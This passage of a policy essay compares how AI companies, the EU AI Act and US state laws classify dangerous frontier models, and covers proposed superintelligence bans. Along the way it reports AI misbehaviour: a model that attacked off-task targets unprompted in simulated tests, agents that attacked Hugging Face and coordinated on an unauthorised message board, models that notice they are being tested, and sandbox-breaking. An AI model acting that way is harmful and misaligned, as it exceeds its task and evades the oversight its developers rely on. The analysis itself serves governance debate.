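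Some of their examples go well beyond hacking and disease. An AI that could locate submarines or every mobile nuclear launcher might undermine nuclear deterrence, even if it were useless for everything else. No measure of general intelligence would single out such a system, but the twelve company policies that METR reviewed don't list it as a threat either. Naming skills one at a time covers only the dangers people have thought of, and Hendrycks and colleagues admit that some future weapons are "unknown unknowns". A general label at least prompts people to look for other dangers.

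The sensible compromise is to base rules and tests on named skills, and to check whether the list of skills is still complete when general ability has risen substantially.

### How company levels work

Most large developers have turned such lists into policy. By December 2025, METR had found twelve companies with published safety policies for frontier models, and nine of them used capability thresholds. The most common thresholds concern biological weapons, cyberattacks and automated AI research.

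Anthropic published the first of these policies in September 2023. Its Responsible Scaling Policy worked like this:

1. Anthropic described a dangerous capability and the safeguards that a model with that capability would need.
2. It tested new models for the capability.
3. If a model had it, or Anthropic could not rule it out, the company applied the stricter safeguards.

In its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), Anthropic promised not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risks acceptable. The policy called each set of safeguards an AI Safety Level, or ASL. Strictly speaking, ASL-3 was a standard of protection and not a kind of model, although people often speak of "an ASL-3 model". The policy described ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail but left the higher levels largely undefined, because Anthropic didn't yet know what stronger models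 would be like.

Anthropic replaced this scheme in February 2026 with version 3.0 of the policy. Anthropic (2026) kept its existing ASL-3 protections and the general idea of matching safeguards to capabilities, but the full map from capabilities to safeguards is now a recommendation for the whole industry. Anthropic separately lists what it plans to do regardless of what its competitors do, and calls many of those plans public goals, not hard commitments. It also publishes regular Risk Reports, which assess its models and safeguards together.

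Version 3.0 and its later revisions also have thresholds. Two of them concern chemical and biological weapons:

- CB-1: the model can significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds to create or obtain known weapons and use them.
- CB-2: the model could take the place of world-leading specialists in developing a new weapon from start to finish.

OpenAI has two capability levels in each field it tracks. A High capability significantly increases the risk from an existing route to severe harm, and OpenAI requires safeguards before it deploys such a model. A Critical capability creates a meaningful risk of an unprecedented kind of threat, so OpenAI also requires safeguards during development. In biology, a model is High if it gives novices meaningful help with known threats. It is Critical if it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if it can complete the whole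 engineering or synthesis process without people. In cyber security, OpenAI's 2025 framework reserves Critical for models that can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help, or can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems when given only a general goal.

The most useful part of OpenAI's distinction is when safeguards begin. A dangerous model can do harm before it is released, for example if someone steals its weights or it attacks someone during a test.

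Google DeepMind starts with the main ways a model could cause severe harm, then works out the minimum capabilities the model would need for each. These are its Critical Capability Levels, and they cover misuse, machine learning research and misalignment. A model reaches the level for weapons if it gives people with low to medium resources enough help to increase expected harm on a severe scale. This definition combines severity, the user, uplift and likelihood, which makes it hard to test, because a laboratory can measure how well volunteers do a task but not how many terrorists would attempt it.

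### What the ratings rested on

A rating may reflect a finding about a model or a decision to be careful. The clearest case of caution is Claude Opus 4, to which Anthropic said it was applying ASL-3 as a precaution in *Activating AI Safety Level 3 protections* (2025). The company had tested how much the model helped people acquire biological weapons, and how it performed on virology and on evading the checks that DNA companies run. According to a summary of Anthropic's *System card* (2025), the results did not let it rule out the dangerous level of uplift. By applying ASL-3, Anthropic did not claim that Opus 4 could help a novice build a weapon.

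On 7 August 2026, OpenAI said it could not rule out that GPT-6 Astra had reached Critical in cyber security, and it paused internal work on the model wherever that work didn't meet stricter controls. *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September, named Astra as OpenAI's first model at that level. A test by the UK AI Security Institute later gave the rating some outside support. *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (The Next Web, September 2026) reported that the institute had switched off OpenAI's cyber safeguards in a pre-release version. In 29.2% of simulated runs, the model attacked targets outside its task by tampering with software they relied on, without being asked to. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% of runs. This is good evidence that Astra can mount such attacks in a simulation and sometimes does so unprompted, but weaker evidence about attacks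 on hospitals or power stations, whose staff would be trying to stop it.

Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 5.5, which it released on 22 September 2026, met CB-1 but not CB-2. Three weeks earlier, it had reached the same conclusion about a stronger model in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, though with some uncertainty about CB-2.

The evidence behind such judgements includes exercises like one the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz describes in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, in which teams used Claude Mythos 5.2 on stand-ins for weapons work. One task involved viruses that infect bacteria. Graders estimated that teams would have needed 15 working days to produce the same reports without the model, compared with 8.4 days for reports produced with Opus 5.5. Most participants said that without Mythos 5.2 they could not have finished in the 16 hours allowed. If teams had the same 16 hours (two working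 days) with both models, they worked about 7.5 times as fast with Mythos 5.2 as with no model, and about 4.2 times as fast with Opus 5.5.

However, no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. The model was good at reviewing literature and analysing data, but it misjudged which ideas were new and which technical details mattered. A world-leading specialist has that kind of judgement, so the decision not to rate the model CB-2 looks right. Mowshowitz agrees, but complains that Anthropic hasn't said what result would have led it to choose that rating. Without that information, readers can see the scores rise with each model but can't tell how close they are to CB-2.

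Anthropic's AI research threshold can be met without a dangerous model. Anthropic can either build a model that could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or "observe or expect" that AI is doubling the pace of progress, so that one year brings as much improvement as two would have without it. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic said in a stock market filing on 10 November 2026 that it had met the threshold in the second way. Anthropic based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expects from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones. Playtech's *Anthropic a declanșat alarma privind inteligența artificială capabilă să se îmbunătățească singură* describes the same change. The day before the filing, Anthropic had said that Mythos 5.2 itself did not meet the threshold.

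Those statements are compatible, because one is about a single model and the other is about the company's research as a whole. It is also reasonable to act on a forecast when most measurements, such as benchmarks, show that research has sped up only after that research is done. But outsiders can't check Anthropic's forecast, because the company hasn't said which future models it means or how much acceleration it expects. Zinner's article names a bot as co-author, so the filing itself is a better source for its exact wording.

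Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 5 uses "Opus- or Mythos-class models" for tiers of the company's own products, not for levels of harm. An official or journalist who called a rival's model "Mythos-class" would need to say which version of Mythos and which ability they meant, because Anthropic keeps updating the product. The name is also awkward because Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes Fable and Mythos as the same underlying model with different safeguards. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), Fable blocks high-risk cyber tasks and most biology research, while organisations can apply for approval to use Mythos. The danger to the public therefore depends partly on how well Anthropic checks those applications.

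### Grading your own model

The companies that assign these ratings lose money if a rating delays a release. NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026) cites legal experts who think the demands of being a public company could impair Anthropic's judgment about safety. In its prospectus, Anthropic warns investors that it may not correctly identify which capabilities to restrict.

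Developers reply that they let outsiders check their work. METR, the UK AI Security Institute and Frontier Design tested the model behind Mythos 5.2 before its release. METR also reviewed what Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report said about AI research, with access to the unredacted text. Anthropic had said that progress was speeding up by less than a factor of 2. METR calculated from the private figures that the factor was 1.97 and thought the public version understated the acceleration. METR considered it plausible that Anthropic had crossed the threshold by 15 July, although most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking it had not.

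That review did its job by finding a number very close to the line and reporting it publicly. But Anthropic decided what the public could see. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish conceded that heavy redactions make METR's work harder to check. He argued that publishing the causes of the speed-up would help competitors go faster too. That seems a fair reason to withhold research methods, but a weaker one to withhold the forecasts behind a safety rating. Outside checks are also less complete in biology. The card for Mythos 5.1 reported no independent assessment of its chemical and biological abilities, though outsiders had reviewed other risks.

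Dario Amodei goes further and wants the law to require independent checks. His *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) argues that the size of AI's risks depends heavily on the choices of those who build and govern it. He would have government agencies or licensed organisations test models, and would let regulators block a release or even internal use (Mathur, *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*). This would answer the objection, but until a legislature adopts it, Anthropic can still decide for itself, as it did when it delayed training its next model from November to January.

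Even an honest examiner may be unable to give a clear answer. Anthropic found that its models passed most of the quick tests for biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests didn't show that the risk was high either. It supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were ambiguous, and stronger models were available by the time such studies ended. Anthropic calls this the "zone of ambiguity". An article by gentic.news argues that such gaps in measurement bias ratings towards "not crossed". This is true if a company must prove that a model is dangerous before acting. Anthropic can answer that it put protections in place against both known and new weapons for Claude Mythos 5, even though it judged that the model met only CB-1.

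Models may recognise tests, which is a growing problem. According to Help Net Security, no other recent Claude model has voiced suspicions of being tested as often as Mythos 5.2 and Fable 5.2. Anthropic accepts that this makes their behaviour outside tests harder to predict.

### Levels that move and don't match

A developer can also rewrite a threshold as a model approaches it. Anthropic (2026) changed CB-2, its threshold for new weapons, on 26 May 2026. According to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, the old wording covered models that could help moderately resourced teams with expert support. The new wording requires a model that could replace world-leading specialists. Two weeks later, Anthropic wrote in its system card for Mythos 5 that the model without safeguards could significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors but didn't meet CB-2, a conclusion that would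 have been much harder to justify under the old wording.

Anthropic calls the change a clarification that tracks the threat more closely. The new wording has a rationale, since helping people read papers faster is very different from inventing a weapon. But replacing a team's best member is a higher standard than helping the team, and a company that raises the standard just before an important rating should expect suspicion. Anthropic could reduce that suspicion by publishing the rating under both versions.

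Critics' larger complaint about version 3.0 was that Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitment to slow down or stop if it can't show that risks are under control. Nathan Calvin includes this in a list of criticisms that Mowshowitz relays in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. Anthropic replies that no company could meet the highest standards alone. It cites a report on protecting model weights in which RAND says that stopping the most capable state hackers is "currently not possible" and will probably take help from national security agencies. Anthropic says it could have written easy requirements for ASL-4 and ASL-5 but chose to admit the problem instead.

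That is more honest than quietly lowering the standard, but it doesn't answer the critics, because a company that can't make a model safe on its own could still decline to build it. Anthropic now states in its policy that it remains free to pause, which is much weaker than promising to do so. The company keeps a public log of changes to the policy, and its August *Risk Report* (2026) has sections on the revised thresholds, so readers can at least see when the thresholds have changed.

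The companies' levels also don't match one another. The table compares three companies' levels for biological weapons. Microsoft has four levels: Low, Medium, High and Critical.

| What the model can do | Anthropic | OpenAI | Microsoft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meaningfully help someone with a science degree to make a known weapon | CB-1 | High | High |
| Make it much easier for a low-skilled person to make a known weapon | CB-1 | High | Critical |
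| Enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new weapon, without replacing the best specialists | Below CB-2 | Critical | Critical |

A newspaper could therefore report one model as "High" and another as "Critical" when both have the same ability. Microsoft defends its descriptive thresholds by arguing that understanding of these risks is still changing and a policy needs flexibility. That explains why a company might avoid fixed test scores, but not why each company needs its own terms. Companies could keep separate safeguards and still agree on a few shared descriptions, each specifying who gets help, to do what, and compared with which tools.

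### The five cases by possible harm

GPT-6 Astra (A) falls between California's line and Wood's. A model that deserves a Critical rating seems well able to carry out an unsupervised cyberattack that causes $1 billion in damage. Killing 100 million people quickly through computer networks would be far harder, and nothing OpenAI or the UK institute has published shows that Astra could do it.

The agents that attacked Hugging Face (B) carried out an unsupervised cyberattack, which is one of the acts SB 53 lists. There is no sign that the attack came near 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. But the law defines a risk, so the harmless outcome doesn't rule out that these agents posed one, since they might have broken into a hospital instead. Capability ratings don't fully capture this case because they measure what a model can do, and the surprise was what the agents chose to do together.

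Harm is the right criterion for the biological design model (C), but its class depends on how each definition is worded. It is potentially catastrophic AI if a skilled person could use it to make a disease that kills more than 100 million people. It would also meet OpenAI's description of Critical if it enabled an expert to develop a highly dangerous new pathogen. It might not meet CB-2, because it designs pathogens very well but can't develop a weapon from start to finish. It would probably fall outside SB 53's "catastrophic risk", which covers only general-purpose models. G42's policy, one of those METR reviewed, is unusual in mentioning biological design tools.

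The million professionals (D) may cross more thresholds than their modest ability suggests. Each copy can do what a median virologist does at a desk. That could greatly help a novice, so a single copy might well meet CB-1 or OpenAI's High. The thresholds leave out the other 999,999 copies, which could help thousands of novices at once or work together on one attack. For this case, a tester would have to measure the harm the whole fleet makes possible.

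The AI researcher (E) could meet Anthropic's research threshold by doubling the pace of progress, long before it hurt anyone. Whether it is potentially catastrophic in Wood's sense depends on what counts as "a central role". If E designed a successor that killed 100 million people, most people would probably say E had played one. If E only suggested a training method that five companies later used, its role is much less clear, and a regulator who waited to settle the question would have missed the chance to restrict E.

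## Legal categories for the most capable models

Regulators who want to act before anyone is hurt need a class of models that developers can recognise in advance. Legislators have mostly defined these classes by training compute. In the United States, the usual name is "frontier model", a term that first referred to models with dangerous abilities.

### How "frontier AI" got into law

The term spread quickly in 2023. That July, *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart et al., 2023) defined frontier AI models as "highly capable foundation models that could exhibit sufficiently dangerous capabilities". Its examples of such capabilities included letting a non-expert make a biological weapon, mounting catastrophic cyberattacks, and escaping human control through deception.

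They chose "could" because many of their proposed rules would apply before anyone knew what a model was able to do. They didn't think any model then in use had such capabilities, but they advised regulators to assume that the next generation might. Their class is wider than the class of intermediate systems because it includes models that turn out to be harmless.

Companies and governments took up the word "frontier" almost at once. *What term to use for AI in different policy contexts?* cites as examples the British government's goals for its AI Safety Summit and the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose first members were Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. It also points out that people were already using the term in two ways, for the most advanced models at the time and, as Anderljung and colleagues did, for models that might be dangerous.

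The declaration that governments signed at the summit, held at Bletchley Park in November 2023, combined the two meanings. It applied "frontier" both to general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced ones of the day and to narrow AI that could cause harm. The later American laws left out the narrow systems.

Anderljung and colleagues said their own definition was too imprecise for binding rules. As one option, which they didn't firmly recommend, they suggested treating any foundation model trained with more than 10^26 operations as possibly dangerous and exempting those below. The state laws that followed defined a frontier model solely by a version of this rough threshold.

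California's first attempt, SB 1047, also set a threshold of 10^26 operations, together with a training cost of more than $100 million. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024, partly because he thought a focus on the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security when smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous. A year later he signed its successor, SB 53, which has the same compute threshold. His objection applies less strongly to SB 53 because a badly placed threshold does less damage in a law that is mostly about disclosure.

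### The EU's systemic-risk models

The EU's AI Act starts with a broad class, the general-purpose AI model. The definition in the Future of Life Institute's *Article 51* covers models that display significant generality and can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. It excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market.

A general-purpose model can then fall into a stricter class, models "with systemic risk", in either of two ways set out in activeMind.legal's *Article 51*:

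- It has high-impact capabilities, which evaluators judge with suitable technical tools, including benchmarks.
- The European Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent, either on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel.

The Act presumes that a model meets the first condition if its training took more than 10^25 operations in total, according to the European Commission's guidelines (2025). To contest this, a developer must show from the model's capabilities that the model doesn't present a systemic risk despite its compute, according to *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025). The Commission then decides whether the argument is good enough.

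In the EU, the legal test is therefore capability, and compute is only evidence of it. Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 111* defines "high-impact capabilities" as those that match or exceed the ones recorded in the most advanced general-purpose models. Because this standard is relative, an older model could fall short of it and still be dangerous, in which case the Commission might have to rely on the presumption or on its power to designate.

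The criteria for designation, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Annex XIII*, begin with the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model), the quality or size of the training data, and training compute. Officials can use this power to correct for the weaknesses of compute as a measure, but compute is itself one of the first three criteria listed.

According to The Star's *AI models with systemic risks given pointers on how to comply* (2025), a developer in this class must evaluate its model, assess and reduce risks, try to provoke harmful behaviour in tests, report serious incidents to the Commission, and protect the model from theft and misuse. The classification does not depend on revenue, so a small company with a large training run is in the same class as Google.

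### One definition in three states

California, New York and Illinois define a frontier model in almost the same words, as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations. A foundation model must be trained on a broad data set, designed for generality of output, and adaptable to a wide range of distinctive tasks. The operation count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification by the developer.

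Anyone who trains such a model, or starts to, is a "frontier developer". A frontier developer is "large" if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year. The table compares the resulting duties.

| Law | Compute line | Applies from | Every developer in the class | Large developers only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25, open to challenge | August 2025 | Evaluation, risk reduction, incident reports, security | No separate tier |
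| California SB 53 | 10^26 | January 2026 | Basic report on each new model; critical incidents reported within 15 days | Published safety framework; summaries of risk assessments |
| New York RAISE Act | 10^26 | January 2027 | Same basic report; incidents within 72 hours | As in California, plus an ownership statement every two years and a share of the regulator's costs |
| Illinois SB 315 | 10^26 | January 2027 | Same basic report; incidents within 72 hours | As in New York, but with a yearly statement; framework and annual independent audit from 2028 |

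All three states shorten the deadline to 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. None of them forbids a developer to release a model because it is dangerous. A large developer must describe its own thresholds for catastrophic risk, publish its findings and follow its own framework. Under the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, a developer that fails to do so can be fined up to $1 million for the first violation and up to $3 million for each later one.

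As first signed, New York's RAISE Act covered only models whose training compute cost more than $100 million and some cheaper models made by distillation, which means using a larger model or its outputs to train a smaller one with similar abilities. JD Supra gives the threshold for distilled models as more than $5 million. The state then amended the act to match California's definition, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*.

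The amendment sensibly dropped the cost test, which would have exempted more models as chips got cheaper, even if they were trained with the same number of operations. But it also dropped the clause on distillation, so a small model that has learned most of what a frontier model can do may fall outside the law.

Illinois went further than the other two by requiring audits. Governor J.B. Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, and Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* calls the bill's audit requirement the first of its kind in any state. The engrossed text of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* bars the auditor and the developer from having a financial interest in each other, and bars payment that depends on the result. The audit covers compliance with the rules on frameworks and reports, so a company with an extremely dangerous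 model could receive a clean report if it had disclosed the danger and followed its own procedures.

Only three states have such laws, but Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) argues that they are a national standard in practice, because companies will offer their most advanced models in those states as well as everywhere else.

### What a training budget buys

A common estimate of the compute needed to train a language model is:

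C ≈ 6 × N × D

Here *N* is the number of active parameters, meaning those the model uses for each token (a word or part of a word), and *D* is the number of tokens in the training data. For each token, running the model takes about two operations per active parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more.

Take a model with 200 billion active parameters, trained on 15 trillion tokens:

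C ≈ 6 × (2 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 1.8 × 10^25

This total is nearly twice the EU threshold and less than a fifth of the American one. The model would therefore be presumed to pose systemic risk under EU law but would not count as a frontier model under California law. To reach the American threshold of 10^26 operations, its developer would have to train it on about 83 trillion tokens instead of 15 trillion.

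The formula covers only the main training run. Suppose another developer uses 8 × 10^25 operations for that run and later uses 3 × 10^25 for reinforcement learning. The total is 1.1 × 10^26, so the model crosses the American threshold only after the second stage. Companies now do a lot of this later training, so they could easily avoid a law that didn't count it.

A fixed number of operations also buys more ability as researchers find better training methods. Suppose these methods become three times more efficient each year. The first model's budget will then buy what 10^26 operations once did after *t* years, where:

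1.8 × 10^25 × 3^t = 10^26

t = ln(5.56) / ln(3) ≈ 1.6

So after about 1.6 years, a developer could use 1.8 × 10^25 operations, well below the American threshold, to train a model as good as those the threshold was meant to cover. If efficiency only doubled each year, this would take about 2.5 years.

Anderljung and colleagues foresaw the problem and suggested a threshold that falls by a formula based on new models' benchmark results, much as some dollar amounts in American law rise with inflation. If efficiency tripled each year, a threshold that began at 10^26 would have to fall to 3.3 × 10^25 after one year, 1.1 × 10^25 after two (close to the EU's figure) and 3.7 × 10^24 after three.

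In Europe, however, the complaint is that the threshold already covers too many models. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, April 2026) reported that tens of models were expected to pass 10^25 within months. Experts and EU governments had urged an update, but the Commission had not committed to one. The United States had similar trouble in the 1990s with export controls on "high-performance computers". LawAI notes that the US had to update the threshold six times within a decade as computers improved.

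An "update" could therefore mean raising or lowering the threshold. Raising it would keep the class small and limited to the leading developers, while lowering it would keep the class tied to a fixed level of ability. If the purpose is to prevent catastrophes, the case for lowering it is stronger, because a model doesn't get safer when its rivals improve. But the threshold shouldn't necessarily fall as fast as efficiency rises, because society may get better at defending itself, as Anderljung and colleagues point out. An ability that was dangerous in 2023 may be less so once hospitals have fixed their software.

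### Why legislators still use compute

Developers can estimate how much compute a training run will use before it begins, because large runs are expensive and companies plan them carefully, but they can't know in advance what the model will be able to do. A rule that applies during development, or even at release, therefore needs a measure available early, and compute is about the only one that is both simple and fairly objective.

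Training compute is also a reasonable guide to ability among general-purpose models. Anderljung and colleagues cite evidence that models trained with more compute tend to be better at more things, which makes dangerous abilities more likely. They estimated in 2023 that 10^26 operations would cost nearly $100 million or more, so any developer above a threshold set at that level could probably afford to comply. A university laboratory that trains a model with 10^23 operations is a thousand times below the threshold and can tell that without legal advice.

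The states' revenue test adds to this protection for small developers, but revenue is less closely related to danger than training compute is. A start-up that had raised $5 billion from investors and sold almost nothing could train a model with far more than 10^26 operations and still not count as a large developer. It would have to publish the model's release date, languages and intended uses, but not an assessment of whether the model could help someone make a weapon. Its model could have the same abilities as one from a rival that counts as large because it has $600 million in sales.

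Lawmakers could defend the two tests together as a first attempt that gets information from the few companies most likely to build something dangerous. California takes this view in the findings of SB 53, where it accepts that models from smaller companies or behind the frontier may pose significant catastrophic risks in the future, and that this may require more legislation.

### What training compute leaves out

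A model's ability also depends on how much computation it uses after training, because many models can solve harder problems if they reason for longer before answering. The 200-billion-parameter model uses about two operations per active parameter for each token it produces, or 4 × 10^11. An answer with 1,000 tokens of reasoning therefore takes 4 × 10^14 operations, and one with a million tokens takes 4 × 10^17. The longer reasoning may produce a much better answer, but the training total stays at 1.8 × 10^25 operations. A developer could use less computation for training and more for reasoning, and end up with a stronger product in a lower legal class.

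Running many copies of this model raises the same problem on a larger scale. A million copies, each running at 50 tokens per second, would together perform 2 × 10^19 operations per second. In a little over ten days, they would do as much computation as the whole training run, and none of it would count under the American definitions.

Small specialised models fall outside these categories because they may use little compute and because they aren't general. Anderljung and colleagues excluded them deliberately, arguing that a model built to make pathogens more virulent leads to intended or at least foreseeable harm, so more targeted laws suit it better. That reasoning fits a model designed as a weapon, but they also describe an experiment in which researchers had a narrow drug-discovery system search for the most toxic molecules it could find. It identified more than 40,000 candidates, including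 known chemical weapons and new molecules that it predicted to be at least as deadly. The system was originally built for medical use, so its makers' intentions would not have made the danger obvious.

The rules are also somewhat unclear for models that pass from one developer to another. Suppose a company publishes the weights of a model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations, and a second company adds 2 × 10^25. The total exceeds the American threshold of 10^26, but neither company has performed that many operations itself. California and New York define a frontier developer as someone who has used, or intends to use, at least the amount of compute that defines a frontier model. They tell developers to include the original training run in the total, which suggests that the second company is covered, but its lawyers could argue that it "used" only the compute it paid for.

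### Whether officials can fill the gaps

The EU's power to designate models addresses part of this criticism. The Commission could designate a model trained with 5 × 10^24 operations if long reasoning made it as capable as the leading models. It can do so even if the developer never notified the Commission, as EY (2025) explains. The three American laws give state officials no such power. New York's new AI office can write rules and consider extra reporting requirements, but the statute defines a frontier model.

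Designation helps only with general-purpose models, and only if officials use it. In February 2026, LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* described an internal note in which the Commission prioritized reviewing the compute threshold and set aside work on the systemic-risk criteria. That may be sensible with limited staff, but it leaves the criteria, which are the alternative to the compute threshold, less developed than the threshold.

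The American laws rely on regular reviews. California's Department of Technology must recommend by 1 January 2027, and every year afterwards, whether to change the definitions. It must consider whether developers can tell in advance if they are covered, how simple the test is, and whether outsiders can verify the answer. New York's office will report on recommended changes from 2028 and Illinois's agency from 2029. In each case the legislature would still have to pass an amendment. If training methods became three times more efficient each year, a change that took two years would arrive after efficiency had risen ninefold.

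California's law requires the department reviewing the definition of "frontier model" to keep it focused on models at the frontier of AI development. Following this requirement would probably lead the department to recommend a higher threshold as leading models grow, which would exempt older models that were still dangerous. The legislature could avoid this by adding a second test for models that have shown a dangerous capability, however they compare with the leading models.

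That would bring state law closer to the third remedy, testing capabilities directly. The AI Act allows the European Commission to evaluate general-purpose models itself, and in 2026 it adopted detailed rules under the provisions for evaluations and fines. The Commission's research arm had already published six reports on regulating these models. MLex's *EU publishes studies on AI models' capabilities, categorization, risk evaluation* (2025) says they covered the role of safety benchmarks, compute thresholds and the number of people a model reaches.

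Capability tests measure potential harm more directly, but developers can run them only once there is something to test, and companies' own ratings show that the results are often ambiguous. Anderljung and colleagues considered an alternative that avoids some of these problems, in which regulators would cover only planned models likely to outperform the best model already shown to be safe. But a new algorithm may let a planned model surpass the safe one with less compute, and its developer may not want to reveal the algorithm.

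The two kinds of test work better in sequence. A compute threshold can determine who has to notify the government and run tests, and it can be low because notification takes little effort. The test results can then determine who needs strict safeguards. Europe is closer to this arrangement than the states are, although its capability test still compares models with the leading ones rather than with a set level of danger.

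### The five cases in law

The table shows how each of the five systems would probably fare.

| Case | EU model with systemic risk? | Frontier model in the three states? |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra (A) | Presumably yes | Very probably |
| Agents that attacked Hugging Face (B) | Depends on the model they ran on | Depends on the model they ran on |
| Biological design model (C) | No | No |
| A million professionals (D) | Yes if trained above 10^25, unless rebutted | Only if trained above 10^26 |
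| AI researcher (E) | Doubtful if its developer keeps it in-house | Doubtful, because it may not be general enough |

GPT-6 Astra would count as a frontier model under American state laws because of how much computation OpenAI used to train it. Its Critical rating for cyber capability would make no difference, and if OpenAI had produced the same model with only 9 × 10^25 operations, no state would treat it as a frontier model. The rating would matter more in Europe, where a company that rates its own model Critical would struggle to argue that the model poses no systemic risk.

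The legal class of the agents that attacked Hugging Face depends on their underlying model, so 1,200 agents have the same status as one. SB 53 was already in force in July 2026, but with no known casualties or very large losses, a report would be mandatory only under the clause on models that deceive their developer to get around its controls, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. The clause excludes evaluations designed to elicit such behaviour. This evaluation tested cyber skills, so the exclusion may not apply, but it is unclear whether an unauthorised message board counts as deception. OpenAI might therefore have had no duty to report the incident to California.

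None of these laws covers the biological design model. Even if it were trained with 10^27 operations, it would not meet the requirement of generality. The laws could apply only indirectly, if a company had made the model by fine-tuning a large foundation model. The original model could then count as a frontier model, and the company that trained it would have to consider this kind of misuse.

The million professionals easily meet the generality requirement, so their legal status depends on the training run. If they run on the 200-billion-parameter model, the European presumption applies to them, and they have no special status in the United States. Neither result would change if the owner went from ten copies to a million. European officials can consider a model's market reach, but an owner who kept every copy inside one company might have a great deal of power despite having almost no reach.

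The AI researcher, E, is harder to classify under the state laws. It may have learned from a broad data set, but a model that is good only at AI research is hardly designed for generality. If it did qualify, the American laws would suit it better than the European one in one respect, because they require large developers to assess the risks of using a model internally, as E would be used. The EU Act excludes research before a model reaches the market, which gives E's developer an argument that the Act does not apply. The states' definition would also apply to E's developer as soon as it started to train a successor with more than 10^26 operations, but not if E had found a way to build that successor with a tenth as many.

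## Proposed bans on superintelligence and the systems below the line

Some campaigners and members of Congress want to ban superintelligence outright, whereas none of the three state laws forbids a dangerous model. Such a ban would also have to establish how weaker systems are treated, so it would classify intermediate systems even if its supporters didn't intend that.

### The statement of October 2025

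In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter that asked AI companies to stop training systems "more powerful than GPT-4" for at least six months. Its October 2025 statement sets a much higher line, calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is strong public buy-in and broad scientific consensus that developers will do it "safely and controllably". Tens of thousands of people signed the statement, including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act Section by Section* (2026), a summary of a separate American bill, quotes both the letter and the statement.

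The institute counts an AI as superintelligent only if it significantly outperforms all humans at essentially all cognitive tasks, so the statement permits almost every intermediate system. For example, each of the million professionals (D) only equals the median professional. The number of AIs could matter, since Max Tegmark told CBS News that a cluster of AIs smarter than all eight billion people together "would certainly count". But a million median professionals fall far short of that.

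The AI researcher (E) is also legal, because it excels at one thing. Its owner would break the prohibition only by using it to develop a superintelligence. The statement doesn't specify how to find out whether the owner is doing that, or who decides when scientists have reached a consensus. These gaps don't matter much in a petition, which only has to gather support for a goal, but a law would have to fill them.

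### What the Sanders and Casar bills define

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have tried to write such a law. Their Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act is S. 5493 in the Senate and H.R. 10538 in the House. Part of their case, in Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, is that Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic had each promised to stop or pause if their models outran their safeguards, and that none had taken meaningful steps to do so. (OpenAI had paused some training after the attack on Hugging Face.)

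On 3 September 2026, Sanders and Casar's *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* defined "superintelligence" as AI that can "match or exceed" people across "a broad range of domains or tasks", or that someone could easily modify to do so. Many existing chatbots arguably met that definition. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra the same day, as Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) noted. The definition narrowed before the bill reached Congress.

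When the sponsors introduced the bill on 23 September, they defined superintelligence as an AI that exceeds human performance across most domains or could destroy or disempower humanity, including by overthrowing the federal government, according to the press release in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*. Their earlier summary also included "undermining" the government, which a less capable system, such as a good propaganda program, might be able to do.

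The bill bans any AI that meets either of two criteria, one based on comparison with people and the other on control. In a broadcast interview excerpted in Grabien's *Dem Rep. Casar*, Casar described superintelligence only as AI that people can no longer control or turn off. That description omits AI that is perfectly obedient but beats people in most domains, which the bill also bans.

Whether the million professionals (D) are covered still depends on whether "human" means an ordinary individual or a specialist in each field. D exceeds any ordinary individual across most domains, since no single person is a competent lawyer, accountant, programmer and virologist, but it does not exceed the specialists. The September summary's "match or exceed" would have covered D on both readings.

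### What the bills pause and what they prohibit

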